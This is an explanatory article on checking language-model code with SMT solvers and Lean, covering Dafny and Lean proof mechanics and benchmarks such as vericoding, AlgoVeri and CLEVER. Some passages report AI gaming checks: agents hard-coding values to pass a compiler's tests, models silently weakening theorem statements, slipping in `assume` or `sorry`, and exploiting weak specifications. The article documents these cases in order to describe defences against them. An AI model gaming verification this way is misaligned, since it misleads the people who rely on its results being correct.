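# Checking language-model outputs with SMT solvers and proof assistants: what verified code generation can and cannot guarantee

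## What a solver or proof assistant checks, and what it takes on trust

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, a precise description of what it must do, and having a machine check the proof. For a long time, engineers used it only for a few systems where errors have very serious consequences, because the proofs took so much labour. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), an essay by a researcher who works on verified compilers. Language models have reduced the labour required. The same researcher had a model write 7,800 lines of proof about a compiler in about four days, while a comparable proof had previously taken several months by hand.

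Two kinds of tool do the checking. A program verifier, such as Dafny or Verus, takes code annotated with its specification, turns both into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver. The solver automatically decides whether there are values, such as numbers or arrays, that make a formula true. A proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq, checks each step of a proof that a person or a model builds.

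### Tests and proofs

Take a program that looks for a number x in an array a, going through the elements in order from the first, and returns an index i. If x is absent, the program returns the length of the array. This is linear search. Its specification consists of three postconditions, which are guarantees about the output:

- i lies between 0 and the length of a, inclusive;
- if i is below the length, then a[i] equals x;
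- no element before position i equals x.

The third matters because a program that ignored the array and always returned its length would satisfy the first two. A precondition is something a program may assume about its input. Linear search has none, but binary search, a faster method, requires the array to be sorted, and whoever calls the program must ensure that it is.

A tester would run the search on the array 4, 7, 7, 9 with x = 7, see the answer 1, and go on to an empty array, an absent number and a match in the last position. Each run checks one input. Even an array of three 64-bit integers has 2^192 possible contents, about 6 × 10^57, so testing can cover almost none of them. A proof treats a and x as unknowns and covers every case at once. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, a 2026 essay from the developers of Lean, shows why this matters for model-written code.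 It describes a C compiler, written by AI agents, with hard-coded values that satisfied its test suite but would not have worked on other inputs. Better tests would probably have caught that, as the essay concedes, but a program fitted to one set of tests can always fail on another.

### From a loop to logical formulas

In Dafny, the search and its specification look like this:

```
method Find(a: array<int>, x: int) returns (i: int)
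  // the answer is in range
  ensures 0 <= i <= a.Length
  // an answer below the length is a match
  ensures i < a.Length ==> a[i] == x
  // there is no earlier match
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] != x
{
  // begin at the first element
  i := 0;
  while i < a.Length && a[i] != x
    // still in range
    invariant 0 <= i <= a.Length
    // no match so far
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] != x
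    // fewer elements remain after each pass
    decreases a.Length - i
  {
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The lines that begin with `//` are comments, which Dafny ignores. The lines that begin with `ensures` are the postconditions, `==>` means "implies", and `forall k` means "for every k". Other Dafny code that calls `Find` can rely only on these three lines. *Getting Started with Dafny* explains that the verifier ignores the body of every method except the one it is verifying.

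Code without loops is easy to handle. The verifier starts from the formula that should hold at the end and works backwards, one statement at a time, to the weakest condition that must have held at the start. For an assignment, it replaces the variable in the formula with the assigned expression. In an example from University of Washington course notes (2026), x must equal 6 after the assignment x := x + 1, so x + 1 = 6 must hold before it, and x must start at 5.

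A loop breaks this method because the number of passes isn't known in advance. Writing out the first k passes as ordinary code covers only inputs on which the loop stops within k passes. The verifier instead uses a loop invariant, a statement that is true before and after every pass. It first checks that the invariant holds when the loop begins. It then discards everything it had established about the variables the loop changes, assumes only the invariant about them, and checks that the invariant still holds after one pass from any such state. If it does, then by induction it holds after any number of passes.

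This yields three proof obligations, logical formulas that must all hold before the program counts as verified. Here n is the length of the array, and I(i) stands for the two invariants together.

1. Entry: I(0) holds.
2. Preservation: if I(i) holds, i < n and a[i] ≠ x, then I(i + 1) holds.
3. Exit: if I(i) holds and the loop condition is false, then the three postconditions hold.

The first is almost trivial. Zero lies between 0 and n, and since no position comes before position 0, nothing there can equal x. For preservation, i < n gives i + 1 ≤ n because i and n are whole numbers. The elements before position i + 1 are those before position i, which differ from x by the invariant, plus a[i], which differs from x by the loop condition. On exit, the first and third postconditions are the two invariants. The second holds because the loop condition "i < n and a[i] ≠ x" is now false, so if i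 is below n, a[i] must equal x.

The checks so far would also pass a loop that runs forever, because it never returns a wrong answer. The `decreases` line rules this out by making Dafny prove that the integer n − i gets smaller on every pass and never drops below zero, so the loop must end. Dafny also proves that every array access stays within bounds. It can do so here because the program reads a[i] only after checking that i < a.Length.

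All of this is mechanical except the choice of invariant. When a model writes Dafny code, much of its work lies there.

### What the solver returns

To prove that a formula holds for all values, a verifier uses the solver to search for values that make the formula's negation true. If none exist, the formula always holds. *Propositional Logic*, a page from the guide to the SMT solver Z3, proves a small theorem this way. The following Z3 query could check the preservation obligation for linear search.

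```
(declare-const n Int)
(declare-const i Int)
(declare-const x Int)
(declare-const a (Array Int Int))
; both invariants hold before the pass
(assert (and (<= 0 i) (<= i n)))
(assert (forall ((k Int))
  (=> (and (<= 0 k) (< k i)) (not (= (select a k) x)))))
; the loop condition is true
(assert (and (< i n) (not (= (select a i) x))))
; after i := i + 1, at least one invariant fails
(assert (not (and (<= 0 (+ i 1)) (<= (+ i 1) n)
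  (forall ((k Int))
    (=> (and (<= 0 k) (< k (+ i 1))) (not (= (select a k) x)))))))
(check-sat)
```

*Basic Commands*, from the same guide, lists three possible results. Here the result is "unsat" (unsatisfiable), which means that no combination of array, number and index makes all these lines true. Breaking an invariant would require i + 1 to be negative or greater than n, or some element before position i + 1 to equal x. The earlier lines rule out each of these, so the obligation holds for every input.

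"Sat" means that the solver has found such values, and it can print them. If the loop body were i := i + 2, the query would have a solution, such as the array 5, 7 with x = 7 and i = 0. One pass takes i from 0 to 2 and skips the 7. That is a real bug, but "sat" can also result from an invariant that is too weak. The University of Washington notes include a correct program that adds up the numbers from 0 to n − 1, with an invariant that doesn't mention the running sum. Z3 returns a counterexample in which n is 6 and the sum is 16, although the program would have reached 15. The invariant doesn't exclude 16, so it needs to be strengthened, and the program can stay as it is.

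The third result, "unknown", means that the solver could not decide. No procedure can settle every formula that mixes "for every k" with arithmetic and arrays, so solvers use rules of thumb to choose which cases to try, and they sometimes run out of time. A verifier counts "unknown" as a failure, so correct code can fail to verify, and a small rewording of the annotations or a new version of the solver can turn success into failure. A wrong "unsat" is more serious because it can lead the verifier to accept incorrect code. It is also harder to detect, since anyone can check a "sat" by putting the values into the formula, whereas a bare "unsat" comes with nothing to inspect.

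### The same claim in Lean

Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, so a program and the theorems about it can share a file. Its standard library already contains a more general form of the search, called `findIdx`, which takes a yes-or-no test and returns the first index whose element passes, or the array's size if none does. With "equals x" as the test, this is linear search. Lean's *Init.Data.Array.Find* library page has a theorem for each postcondition. The index is at most the size (`findIdx_le_size`), and it cannot be negative because it is a natural number. The element at the index passes the test whenever the index is below the size (`findIdx_getElem`), and no earlier element passes (`not_of_lt_findIdx`).

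The smallest piece of the argument is enough to show how a Lean proof works. It is the entry obligation for the second invariant, that no element before position 0 equals x:

```
theorem holds_on_entry (P : Nat → Prop) : ∀ k, k < 0 → P k := by
  intro k h
  exact absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero k)
```

Here P k means "a[k] differs from x". The theorem's statement is everything between its name and `:= by`. The part after the colon, "for every k, if k < 0 then P k", becomes the goal, which is what remains to be proved. The next two lines are tactics, commands that transform the goal. The first introduces an arbitrary k and the assumption h that k < 0, leaving P k as the goal. The second closes that goal by contradiction, because h conflicts with a library theorem that no natural number is below 0.

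The tactics have built a proof term: `fun k h => absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero k)`. This is a function that takes a number k and a proof that k < 0, and returns a proof of P k. In Lean's logic, every statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is a value of that type. Checking a proof is therefore type checking, which is also how a compiler rejects a string where a function expects a number.

In Lean, the kernel does this. The book *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes it as a program with the minimum machinery needed to construct and check expressions in Lean's logic. According to Lean's reference manual, every tactic produces a term that the kernel then checks, so tactics can be long and full of errors without doing harm. The online text *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* sums up this idea, which older proof assistants shared, as "untrusted proof search over a tiny trusted base".

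Ordinary imperative loops need an invariant in Lean too. In Lean's tutorial *Verifying Imperative Programs Using mvcgen*, the user supplies the invariant, and the tactic `mvcgen` returns goals for the start of the loop, each step and the end. These are the same obligations as in the Dafny version, and a single general-purpose tactic, `grind`, proves all of them in the tutorial's first example. Unlike Dafny, which accepts the solver's "unsat" as final, Lean normally requires its automation to produce a term that passes the kernel's check.

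A Lean author can also leave gaps in a proof. The word `sorry` closes any goal without a proof, so an author can state a lemma, use it, and prove it later. Lean warns about the gap where it occurs. But according to the Lean manual's chapter on validating proofs, a theorem that depends on the unproved lemma still gets the check marks that the editor shows for a proved theorem. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom (a statement accepted without proof) that a theorem depends on, and a `sorry` anywhere underneath appears as `sorryAx`. Three standard axioms are harmless: that equivalent statements are equal, that one may choose an element from any non-empty type, and a technical one about treating related objects as equal. Authors can declare other axioms, including false ones. If an author declared 0 = 1 as an axiom, Lean would accept a proof that linear search returns 17 on every input.

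### Proofs from an untrusted author

Finding a proof can take months, but checking one is routine. The kernel checks only the proof term against the statement, so it doesn't matter whether a mathematician or an unreliable language model wrote them. If the proof is wrong, the check fails. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) rely on this in their work on cryptographic code, where two AI provers, Aristotle and Aleph, write the proofs and the Lean kernel checks every one. It is just as safe to let a model write Dafny's invariants, because a bad invariant makes verification fail and cannot make a wrong program pass. Reviewers do need to look for Dafny's `assume` statement, which, like Lean's `sorry`, introduces a claim without proof.

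The check depends on the model leaving the theorem statement unchanged. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* notes that models sometimes silently weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove, and the kernel will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. Lean's manual accordingly groups unreviewed AI proofs with deliberate attempts to mislead, and recommends a tool called comparator for high-stakes cases. A person writes the theorem statement in a trusted file, and comparator builds the submitted proof in an isolated environment, replays it through the kernel, and confirms that it proves that exact statement.

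Because checking is automatic, a model can also use it as feedback. In the compiler project, the model wrote a proof script, ran the checker, read the errors and tried again, sometimes for hours unattended. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* argues that Lean suits this loop better than a solver because Lean shows the remaining goal after each step, while a solver returns only pass or fail. This slightly understates the feedback solvers can provide. The University of Washington verifier reports which obligation failed and gives values that break it, which is often what a programmer most wants to know.

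The verdict can also be used in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and each attempt receives a score, called the reward. The training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely.

### Four premises behind "this code is verified"

A claim that code is verified is always conditional. The specification must match what people wanted, and the checker must be sound, meaning it accepts no false statement. The code that runs must be the code the proof is about, and the environment must behave as the proof assumes. The trusted base is everything outside the proof that must be correct for the proof to mean what it appears to mean.

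The linear search example largely meets the first premise, because for any a and x, exactly one index satisfies all three postconditions. The premise commonly fails when a specification is so weak that some wrong program also satisfies it. But the linear search specification covers only the answer, not the running time. The search stops at the first match, so its running time depends on where the match is. If the array holds secrets, an attacker who can time the search can learn something about them, even though the proof is valid. *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* describes the same problem in a hypothetical encryption library that passes all its tests while its running time varies with bits of the secret key. A proof would rule this out only if the specification required constant running time.

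The second premise requires trusting more software with some tools than with others. A Dafny user trusts the translation of Dafny into Boogie, an intermediate language, then the program that generates the formulas, then the solver. These are large pieces of software, and *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (Nezamabadi, Myreen and Tan, 2025) notes that earlier work had found soundness bugs in Dafny's verifier and compiler. The paper presents a replacement for the formula generator that covers a subset of Dafny and is proved correct in the proof assistant HOL4. Lean's kernel is far smaller, so an error is less likely, but still possible. A kernel bug fixed on 28 July would have let a malicious program prove any theorem (Lean, 2026).

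Dafny verifies source code, but the processor runs the compiled version. Nezamabadi and colleagues use a version of linear search to show how their own compiler transforms a program. It drops the postconditions and invariants, which only the verifier needs, and turns the loop into a recursive function and an early return into an exception. They proved that these changes preserve the program's behaviour, but the standard Dafny compiler comes with no such proof.

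Lean's compiler has had a bug of this kind. Irving (2025) reported in October that the kernel assigned an expression the value 18,446,744,073,709,551,615, while the compiled code gave it the value 1. A program could therefore print the wrong value for the expression despite a correct proof about it. Irving could also derive a contradiction inside Lean, using a tactic that accepts the results of compiled code as proof. A developer posted a fix within five hours. For proofs that use this tactic, `#print axioms` lists an extra axiom, `Lean.trustCompiler`, so a reader can see that they rely on the compiler.

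The last premise covers the operating system, the memory chips and every other program that accesses the data. The proof of linear search assumes that the array doesn't change while the search runs. If another thread writes x into a position that the loop has already passed, the search can return the array's length even though x is now in the array. Proofs also assume that callers meet the preconditions. Dafny makes callers written in Dafny prove this, but it doesn't check programs in other languages that call the compiled code. If such a program passes an unsorted array to a verified binary search, the search can return "not found" for a number that is in the array.

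## The vericoding benchmark: writing code and proof to a given specification

*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) defines vericoding as a task in which a person supplies a specification and a model writes both a program and a proof that the program meets it. The paper contrasts this with "vibe coding", where a model works from a request in ordinary language, with no proof about the result. The benchmark, released in September 2025, contains 12,504 specifications: 3,029 for Dafny, 2,334 for Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 7,141 for Lean.

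The headline success rates were 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, counting a task as solved if at least one of nine models solved it. The highest rates for a single model were 67.5% in Dafny, by Claude Opus 4.1, and 30.9% in Verus and 17.9% in Lean, both by GPT-5.

### Where the tasks come from and what counts as success

The team took tasks from existing verification benchmarks, collections of Python exercises and the documentation of NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. They also wrote 13 Dafny functions for arithmetic on very large numbers, which cryptography relies on, and made 62 tasks from them by varying which helper functions were available. If a source included a program or a proof, they replaced it with a placeholder. If it had only an English description, a model wrote the formal specification, a step called autoformalization.

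A model then translated specifications from one language to another, using the verifier's error messages to correct failed attempts. Another model compared each translation with its original to find lost conditions, such as a postcondition replaced by `true`. After compilation and quality checks, 10,868 tasks remained for the experiments. The team reported 4,006 of the Lean tasks separately because their specifications were weaker, so the 27% covers the other 2,361 Lean tasks.

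In the experiments, a model received a file with holes and returned text to fill each one. A script rejected answers that contained known ways around the checker, such as Lean's `sorry` or Dafny's `assume`. It pasted the other answers into the original file, so that the model couldn't change the specification, and ran the verifier. After a failure, the model received the errors and tried again, up to five attempts in all, or ten on the large-number tasks. Adding the English description to the formal specification did not significantly improve results on the tasks where the team tried it.

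Even this simple procedure can go wrong. The forum post *SPARK is now in the vericoding benchmark* describes 26 tasks that a user added for SPARK, a verifiable subset of the language Ada. The user had once accepted a submission that had no failures only because the verifier had generated no checks for it. The added test script now rejects such files.

### One task from specification to accepted program

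Task LC0045 comes from CLEVER, a smaller Lean benchmark. It concerns a sequence in which each number is the sum of the four before it. With shorter names and a slightly simplified theorem, the model's starting point looks like this:

```
inductive Fib4 : Nat → Nat → Prop
  | base0 : Fib4 0 0
  | base1 : Fib4 1 0
  | base2 : Fib4 2 2
  | base3 : Fib4 3 0
  | step : ∀ n a b c d,
      Fib4 n a → Fib4 (n+1) b → Fib4 (n+2) c → Fib4 (n+3) d →
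      Fib4 (n+4) (a + b + c + d)

def implementation (n : Nat) : Nat := sorry

theorem correctness (n : Nat) : Fib4 n (implementation n) := by sorry
```

`Fib4 n r` means "number n of the sequence is r". The first four rules give the values 0, 0, 2 and 0, and the last rule continues the sequence with 2, 4, 8, 14 and so on. `Fib4` is a relation and Lean cannot run it, so the model can't copy it as the program.

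GPT-5 wrote a program that keeps four neighbouring numbers and shifts them along by one at each step:

```
def state : Nat → Nat × Nat × Nat × Nat
  | 0 => (0, 0, 2, 0)
  | n+1 =>
    let (a, b, c, d) := state n
    (b, c, d, a + b + c + d)

def implementation (n : Nat) : Nat := (state n).1
```

The natural way to prove the theorem is induction on n, but the theorem as stated is too weak for that. The program takes number n + 1 from another part of its state, so knowing that number n is right doesn't establish that number n + 1 is. GPT-5 therefore had to invent and prove a stronger lemma, which serves as a loop invariant: for every n, the four entries of `state n` are numbers n, n + 1, n + 2 and n + 3 of the sequence. For n = 0, these are the four starting values. If the lemma holds for n, then three of the entries for n + 1 are old entries moved one place, and the fourth is a new sum, which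 is number n + 4 by the rule `step`. The program returns the first entry, so the theorem follows.

A different program would have needed a different lemma. *P³* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding the largest number in a non-empty list. If the program calls itself on the rest of the list, the specification can serve directly as the induction hypothesis. A shorter program that uses Lean's built-in `foldl` needs an extra lemma covering every possible starting value. The paper's agent therefore plans the program and the proof together before writing either. Across three benchmarks and four models, it solved 4.6 to 11.2 percentage points more tasks than the better of two simpler agents.

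### Why Dafny scored highest

The three headline rates are not a fair comparison of the languages, because the tasks differed. One task is to find the length of the longest increasing subsequence of an array. The Lean specification requires the correct length, but the Dafny and Verus specifications require only a number between 0 and the length of the array, so a program that always returns 0 passes. The Lean set also included 603 tasks specified in a style that was new at the time, and the nine models together solved 7.6% of them. Without those tasks, Lean's rate would have been about 33%.

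*AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) removed this difference by having experts write specifications with the same meaning in all three languages. The specifications cover 77 textbook algorithms, including sorting, balanced trees and network flow. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved. The AlgoVeri figures count only verified programs that a model also judged to use the requested algorithm.

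| Benchmark and model | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vericoding, any of nine models | 82.2 | 44.3 | 26.8 |
| Vericoding, best single model | 67.5 | 30.9 | 17.9 |
| AlgoVeri, Gemini 3 Flash | 40.3 | 24.7 | 7.8 |
| AlgoVeri, GPT-5.3 Codex | 42.9 | 11.7 | 11.7 |

Dafny still leads when the tasks are the same. The order of Verus and Lean is less certain, because GPT-5.3 Codex solved nine tasks in each, and before the second check it had verified more programs in Lean than in Verus.

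One step in the AlgoVeri version of linear search shows what the solver contributes. The program goes through a sorted array and stops at the first element that is at least as large as a target. The proof must then show that every later element is also at least as large as the target. In Dafny, the author states this in one line, and the solver derives it from the array being sorted. In Verus, the author also converts Rust's machine integers to mathematical ones and states that the current element is no larger than each later one. The Lean proof treats the current position and later positions as separate cases. For the later positions, it applies the sorting assumption and then combines two inequalities using a library theorem that the author must name.

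Gemini 3 Flash's errors fit this explanation. In Dafny, its syntax and type errors largely disappeared within a few rounds of correction, so it could use the remaining rounds to work on invariants and assertions. Its pass rate nearly tripled over 15 rounds. In Verus, syntax and type errors persisted to the end. In Lean, the model often cited theorems that don't exist or misapplied ones that do. Bursuc and colleagues suspect that training data also contributed, since Verus is a young language and models had mostly been trained on Lean used for mathematics.

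### Time-outs and unstable proofs

A Dafny file contains the author's proof hints, and the solver has to find the rest of the proof again each time someone verifies the file. The author writes much less this way, but whether the file verifies depends on the solver's search.

The difficulty usually lies in statements that begin "for every". An array s is sorted if s[i] ≤ s[j] for all positions i ≤ j. A solver can't try every pair, so it applies the statement only when expressions matching a pattern, called a trigger, appear in the formula. In the AlgoVeri specifications, the trigger for sortedness is the pair s[i], s[j], so the solver applies the statement to two positions only after both elements have appeared. The additional line in the Verus proof supplies this pair by mentioning the current element and a later one. If no hint introduces the right expressions, the solver may return "unknown".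 If each application produces new expressions that trigger further applications, the solver may run until it reaches its time limit.

Because the solver searches for a proof, small edits and new solver releases can also break one. Renaming a variable, swapping two lemmas or adding an unrelated fact may make the solver try its options in a different order, so that a proof that used to take a second times out. Engineers call this proof instability. Someone has to find a new hint before the project verifies again, and in a large project this becomes regular maintenance work. Benchmark scores don't measure that work. Bursuc and colleagues used one release of each tool and counted a task as solved the first time the verifier accepted it.

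Lean proofs break too, usually because an update has renamed a theorem or changed what a tactic does. Ganguly, Singh and colleagues (*EUREKA*, 2026) had to edit tasks in AlgoVeri to make them compile under a newer version of Lean. These failures are usually easier to repair than time-outs because Lean shows where the proof stopped.

### From 5% to almost every task

VERINA, a set of 189 hand-curated Lean tasks from the University of California, Berkeley, separately tests a model's ability to write programs, specifications and proofs. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 produced correct code for 72.6% of the tasks, a correct and complete specification for 52.3%, and a valid proof for 4.9%. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) identifies VERINA and CLEVER as the only Lean benchmarks that cover the whole process from an English description to a verified program.

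The newest scores, published in November 2026, come from Ganguly and colleagues at Case Western Reserve University and the Texas Advanced Computing Center. Their agent, EUREKA, runs on the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with no extra training for proofs. It proved 188 of the 189 VERINA tasks when given the program and the specification. The remaining theorem was false because it lacked a precondition, and EUREKA proved that it was false. EUREKA also solved all 77 tasks in the Lean version of AlgoVeri, where it had to write the programs as well as the proofs. At the model's list prices, each VERINA task cost about 6 cents on average and each AlgoVeri task about 9 cents, including failed attempts.

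Companies report similar results, but these need careful reading. Logical Intelligence's product page, *Aleph prover*, lists 100% on VERINA for the company's own prover and 96.8% for Aristotle, from its competitor Harmonic. According to Ganguly and colleagues, Aristotle's figure combines proofs for 84.7% of the tasks with refutations, which are proofs that a task's theorem is false. Aristotle refuted about 23 theorems. Since EUREKA proved all but one of the tasks, it and Aristotle can't have worked on the same version of VERINA.

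Better models explain only part of the rise. In the MIT master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) reran 423 Lean tasks from the vericoding benchmark. Under the original procedure, with reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 solved 24.6% of them, only slightly more than GPT-5's 22.5% in 2025. Yao then let the model reason before answering, kept the whole conversation from one attempt to the next, and added a search tool for Lean's mathematical library. With these changes, GPT-5.4 solved 60.3% within ten model calls and 95.0% within fifty.

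Yao made these changes together, so the thesis doesn't show how much each one contributed. The search tool addresses a weakness that AlgoVeri had exposed, since a model that can look up theorems should be less likely to invent them. GPT-5.4 made about five searches for each answer it submitted. Allowing more calls helped most on the large-number tasks, where its success rate was 19% after ten calls, 32% after twenty, 68% after thirty and 87% after fifty. Even with fifty calls, the smaller GPT-5.4-mini reached only 18% on those tasks.

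Lean's low rates in 2025 therefore had a lot to do with how researchers ran the models. Comparing the languages today is harder, because EUREKA works only in Lean and the recent results for Dafny and Verus come from different tasks. In *AxDafny*, Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026) verified 92.7% of DafnyBench, where the model restores missing annotations to an existing program. For Verus, *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) gives GPT-5.5's scores on VeriContest, a set of 946 competition problems published in May 2026. The model wrote correct code for 92.2% of the problems but completed the proof for only 14.0%, a gap similar to o3's on VERINA a year earlier.

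### What a high score leaves out

Some programs that passed the vericoding benchmark do not do what the task intended. Bursuc and colleagues inspected five randomly chosen successes for each combination of language and source. The specification was too weak in roughly 9% of them, and the translation was poor in another 15%.

Task LC0033 is an example of a weak specification. The program should sort a list and remove duplicates. The specification requires that the result is sorted, and that a number is in the result exactly when it is in the input and occurs once in the result. An empty result meets both requirements for any input, because no number is in it and no number occurs in it once. So when a model returned the empty list every time, Lean accepted the proof. A comment in the file shows the correct answer for a sample input, but Lean ignores comments.

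A specification can also contain the solution. One Dafny task is to count the multiples of k between a and b. Its specification defines that count with the formula ⌊b/k⌋ − ⌊(a − 1)/k⌋, and the program can meet the main condition by calling the function that contains it. Solving this task is therefore weak evidence that a model can program. If the formula had been wrong, a program that called the function would have been wrong too, but its proof would still have been valid.

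Other verified programs give correct answers without using the intended algorithm. When Zhao and colleagues checked which algorithm each program used, Gemini 3 Flash's Dafny score fell from 55.8% to 40.3%. Some of the rejected programs had got past the verifier by using `assume` or something similar. Others were properly verified but simpler, such as a version of union-find (a structure for tracking which items belong together) without the shortcut that makes it fast. The specification described only the results, so the slower version satisfied it.

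The tasks are also small, with most solutions under 100 lines and many tasks involving a single function. In real libraries, several functions share the same data, and their guarantees depend on one another. Li and colleagues built a benchmark from 108 open-source libraries to test such cases. One task models the settings of Fabric, a Python tool for running commands on remote machines. It requires a proof of two properties that each involve more than one function: looking up a setting after storing it returns the stored value, and a higher-priority setting overrides a lower-priority one.

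Proof writing for existing repositories has also advanced. *VeriBase* (2026) describes VeriSoftBench, a set of 500 proof tasks from Lean projects on subjects such as compilers and type systems. The definitions and theorem statements already exist, and the model supplies only the missing proof. Logical Intelligence reports that Aleph solved 94% of a 100-task subset. In October 2026, *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Code, running the model Opus 5, had solved all 100 tasks in its test, but the project did not run the full set.

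## The CLEVER benchmark: when the model writes the specification too

The vericoding benchmark gave each model a specification to meet. People who ask for a program in ordinary English don't supply one, so the model may have to write it too. The proof then shows that the program meets the model's specification, which may differ from what people wanted. This difference is called the specification gap. CLEVER, a Lean benchmark in which the model writes the specification, the program and the proofs, is meant to measure how well models close that gap. A 2026 audit found that about half of CLEVER's own hand-written specifications were faulty.

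### How a specification goes wrong

Linear search needed its third postcondition, that no element before position i equals x, to rule out programs that ignore the array. Without it, Dafny verifies this one:

```
method Find(a: array<int>, x: int) returns (i: int)
  // the answer is in range
  ensures 0 <= i <= a.Length
  // an answer below the length is a match
  ensures i < a.Length ==> a[i] == x
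{
  // ignore the array
  i := a.Length;
}
```

The answer always means "not found". The second postcondition applies only when i is below the length, which never happens. The real linear search also meets this specification, so the verifier's result doesn't distinguish the two programs.

It is easy to make a similar mistake when specifying a sort. If the only postcondition is that the elements end up in ascending order, a program that overwrites the whole array with zeros satisfies it. Requiring the output to have the same length and contain the same values as the input is not enough, because a program could turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 1, 3. The output has to be a rearrangement of the input, with each value occurring as often as before. In Dafny that takes one more line: `ensures multiset(a[..]) == multiset(old(a[..]))`.

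These specifications are too weak. A model rewarded for verified programs can learn to exploit them, which is called specification hacking. In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) illustrate other faults with the simple task of returning any integer y larger than a given integer x. They tested each specification on the inputs −1, 0 and 1, with x + 1 and x + 2 as correct outputs and x and x − 1 as wrong ones.

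| Precondition | Postcondition | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs rejected | Required inputs accepted | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | y > x | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 3 | none |
| none | y ≥ x | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 3 | too weak |
| none | y = x + 1 | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 3 | too strong |
| none | false | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 3 | contradictory |
| x > 0 | y > x | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 1 of 3 | precondition too narrow |
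| false | y > x | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 3 | vacuous |

Suppose a program must take a number x and return a number y greater than x. The specification y ≥ x is too weak, because a program that returns x itself verifies. The specification y = x + 1 is too strict, because although every program that verifies is correct, a correct program that returns x + 2 fails. No program can meet a contradictory specification, so people tend to notice the fault when every attempt at a proof fails.

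A precondition that never holds has the opposite effect. The proof has to cover only inputs that meet the precondition, and there are none, so every program verifies, including one that always returns 17. Checking sample outputs against the postcondition won't reveal the fault, as the perfect scores in the last row show. Calling the program from other Dafny code would reveal it, because Dafny would have to prove that the precondition holds at the call, and it never does.

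### How CLEVER scores a model

Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *CLEVER*, adapted 161 of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. They wrote a reference specification in Lean for each problem and kept it hidden while the model wrote its own. The model has to produce four things:

1. a specification, based on the English description;
2. a proof that this specification is equivalent to the reference;
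3. a program;
4. a proof that the program meets the reference.

The program must meet the reference specification, so a mistake in the model's own specification doesn't affect the program's score. Two specifications count as equivalent if every program that meets either one on all inputs also meets the other on all inputs.

Problem 53 asks for the sum of two integers. The reference specification requires that result − x − y = 0, and a model's specification required that the result equal x + y, so proving the two equivalent only takes rearranging an equation. The reference's odd wording, like `Fib4` in the earlier CLEVER task, is meant to keep a model from copying the specification as its program.

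In the original evaluation, problem 53 was the only one that any model completed. The models, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1, each had ten minutes per problem. The best setup for writing specifications proved 3 of the 161 specifications equivalent to the reference, and the best setup for writing programs proved 14 programs correct.

### What the audit found

In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters of Aarhus University ran three newer coding agents on all of CLEVER. When an agent could not prove two specifications equivalent, it had to say whether one of them was wrong or both were reasonable readings of the task, and support its answer with an argument or a counterexample. Where an agent wrote its own specification, it had two tries with different prompts. The table gives the number of problems out of 161, except in the last row, which leaves out four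 impossible problems explained below.

| Result | Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | Codex CLI with GPT-5.4 | OpenHands with Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own specification judged a valid reading | 158 | 150 | 140 |
| Own specification proved equivalent to the reference | 62 | 60 | 46 |
| Program proved correct against the reference | 104 | 105 | 77 |
| Both of CLEVER's stages passed | 55 | 56 | 35 |
| Program proved correct against own valid specification | 151 | 142 | 118 |

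Claude Code's score rose from 55 to 59 after an extra run in which it wrote up to four specifications for each problem where an earlier one had not matched. By CLEVER's own criterion, the best result is 59 of 161, compared with 1 of 161 in the original evaluation, which used older models and a much shorter time limit.

Most of the remaining failures come from the benchmark. The audit found faults in 80 of the 161 reference specifications, and CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted every finding. Only 78 problems had both a sound reference and a task that could be completed, and all 59 of Claude Code's successes were among these. In 12 of its 19 failures on these problems, Claude Code wrote a specification that was a reasonable reading of the description but differed from the reference.

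The figure of 151 in the last row needs more caution because the agents themselves judged whether their specifications were valid. The researchers inspected Claude's judgements and found them reliable, but CLEVER's creators confirmed only the findings about the benchmark.

One faulty reference is the example that Thakur and colleagues use to show how a good specification prevents copying. Problem 72 asks for a program that returns true exactly when a list q is a palindrome and its sum is at most w. The reference makes four demands on the result:

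```
(result → List.Palindrome q) ∧
(result → List.sum q ≤ w) ∧
(¬ List.Palindrome q → ¬ result) ∧
(¬ (List.sum q ≤ w) → ¬ result)
```

The last two lines repeat the first two in reverse. All four restrict when the program may return true, but none requires it to, so a program that always returns false meets the specification.

The reference for problem 45, the area of a triangle with base a and height h, is missing a pair of parentheses. It should require the area to be 0 if a is 0, and 2 · area / a = h otherwise. Without the parentheses, Lean applies the condition "if a is 0" to the whole statement, so the reference doesn't constrain the area when a is not 0. Nair and colleagues point out that it accepts an area of 999 for a triangle with base 2 and height 3, whose area is 3.

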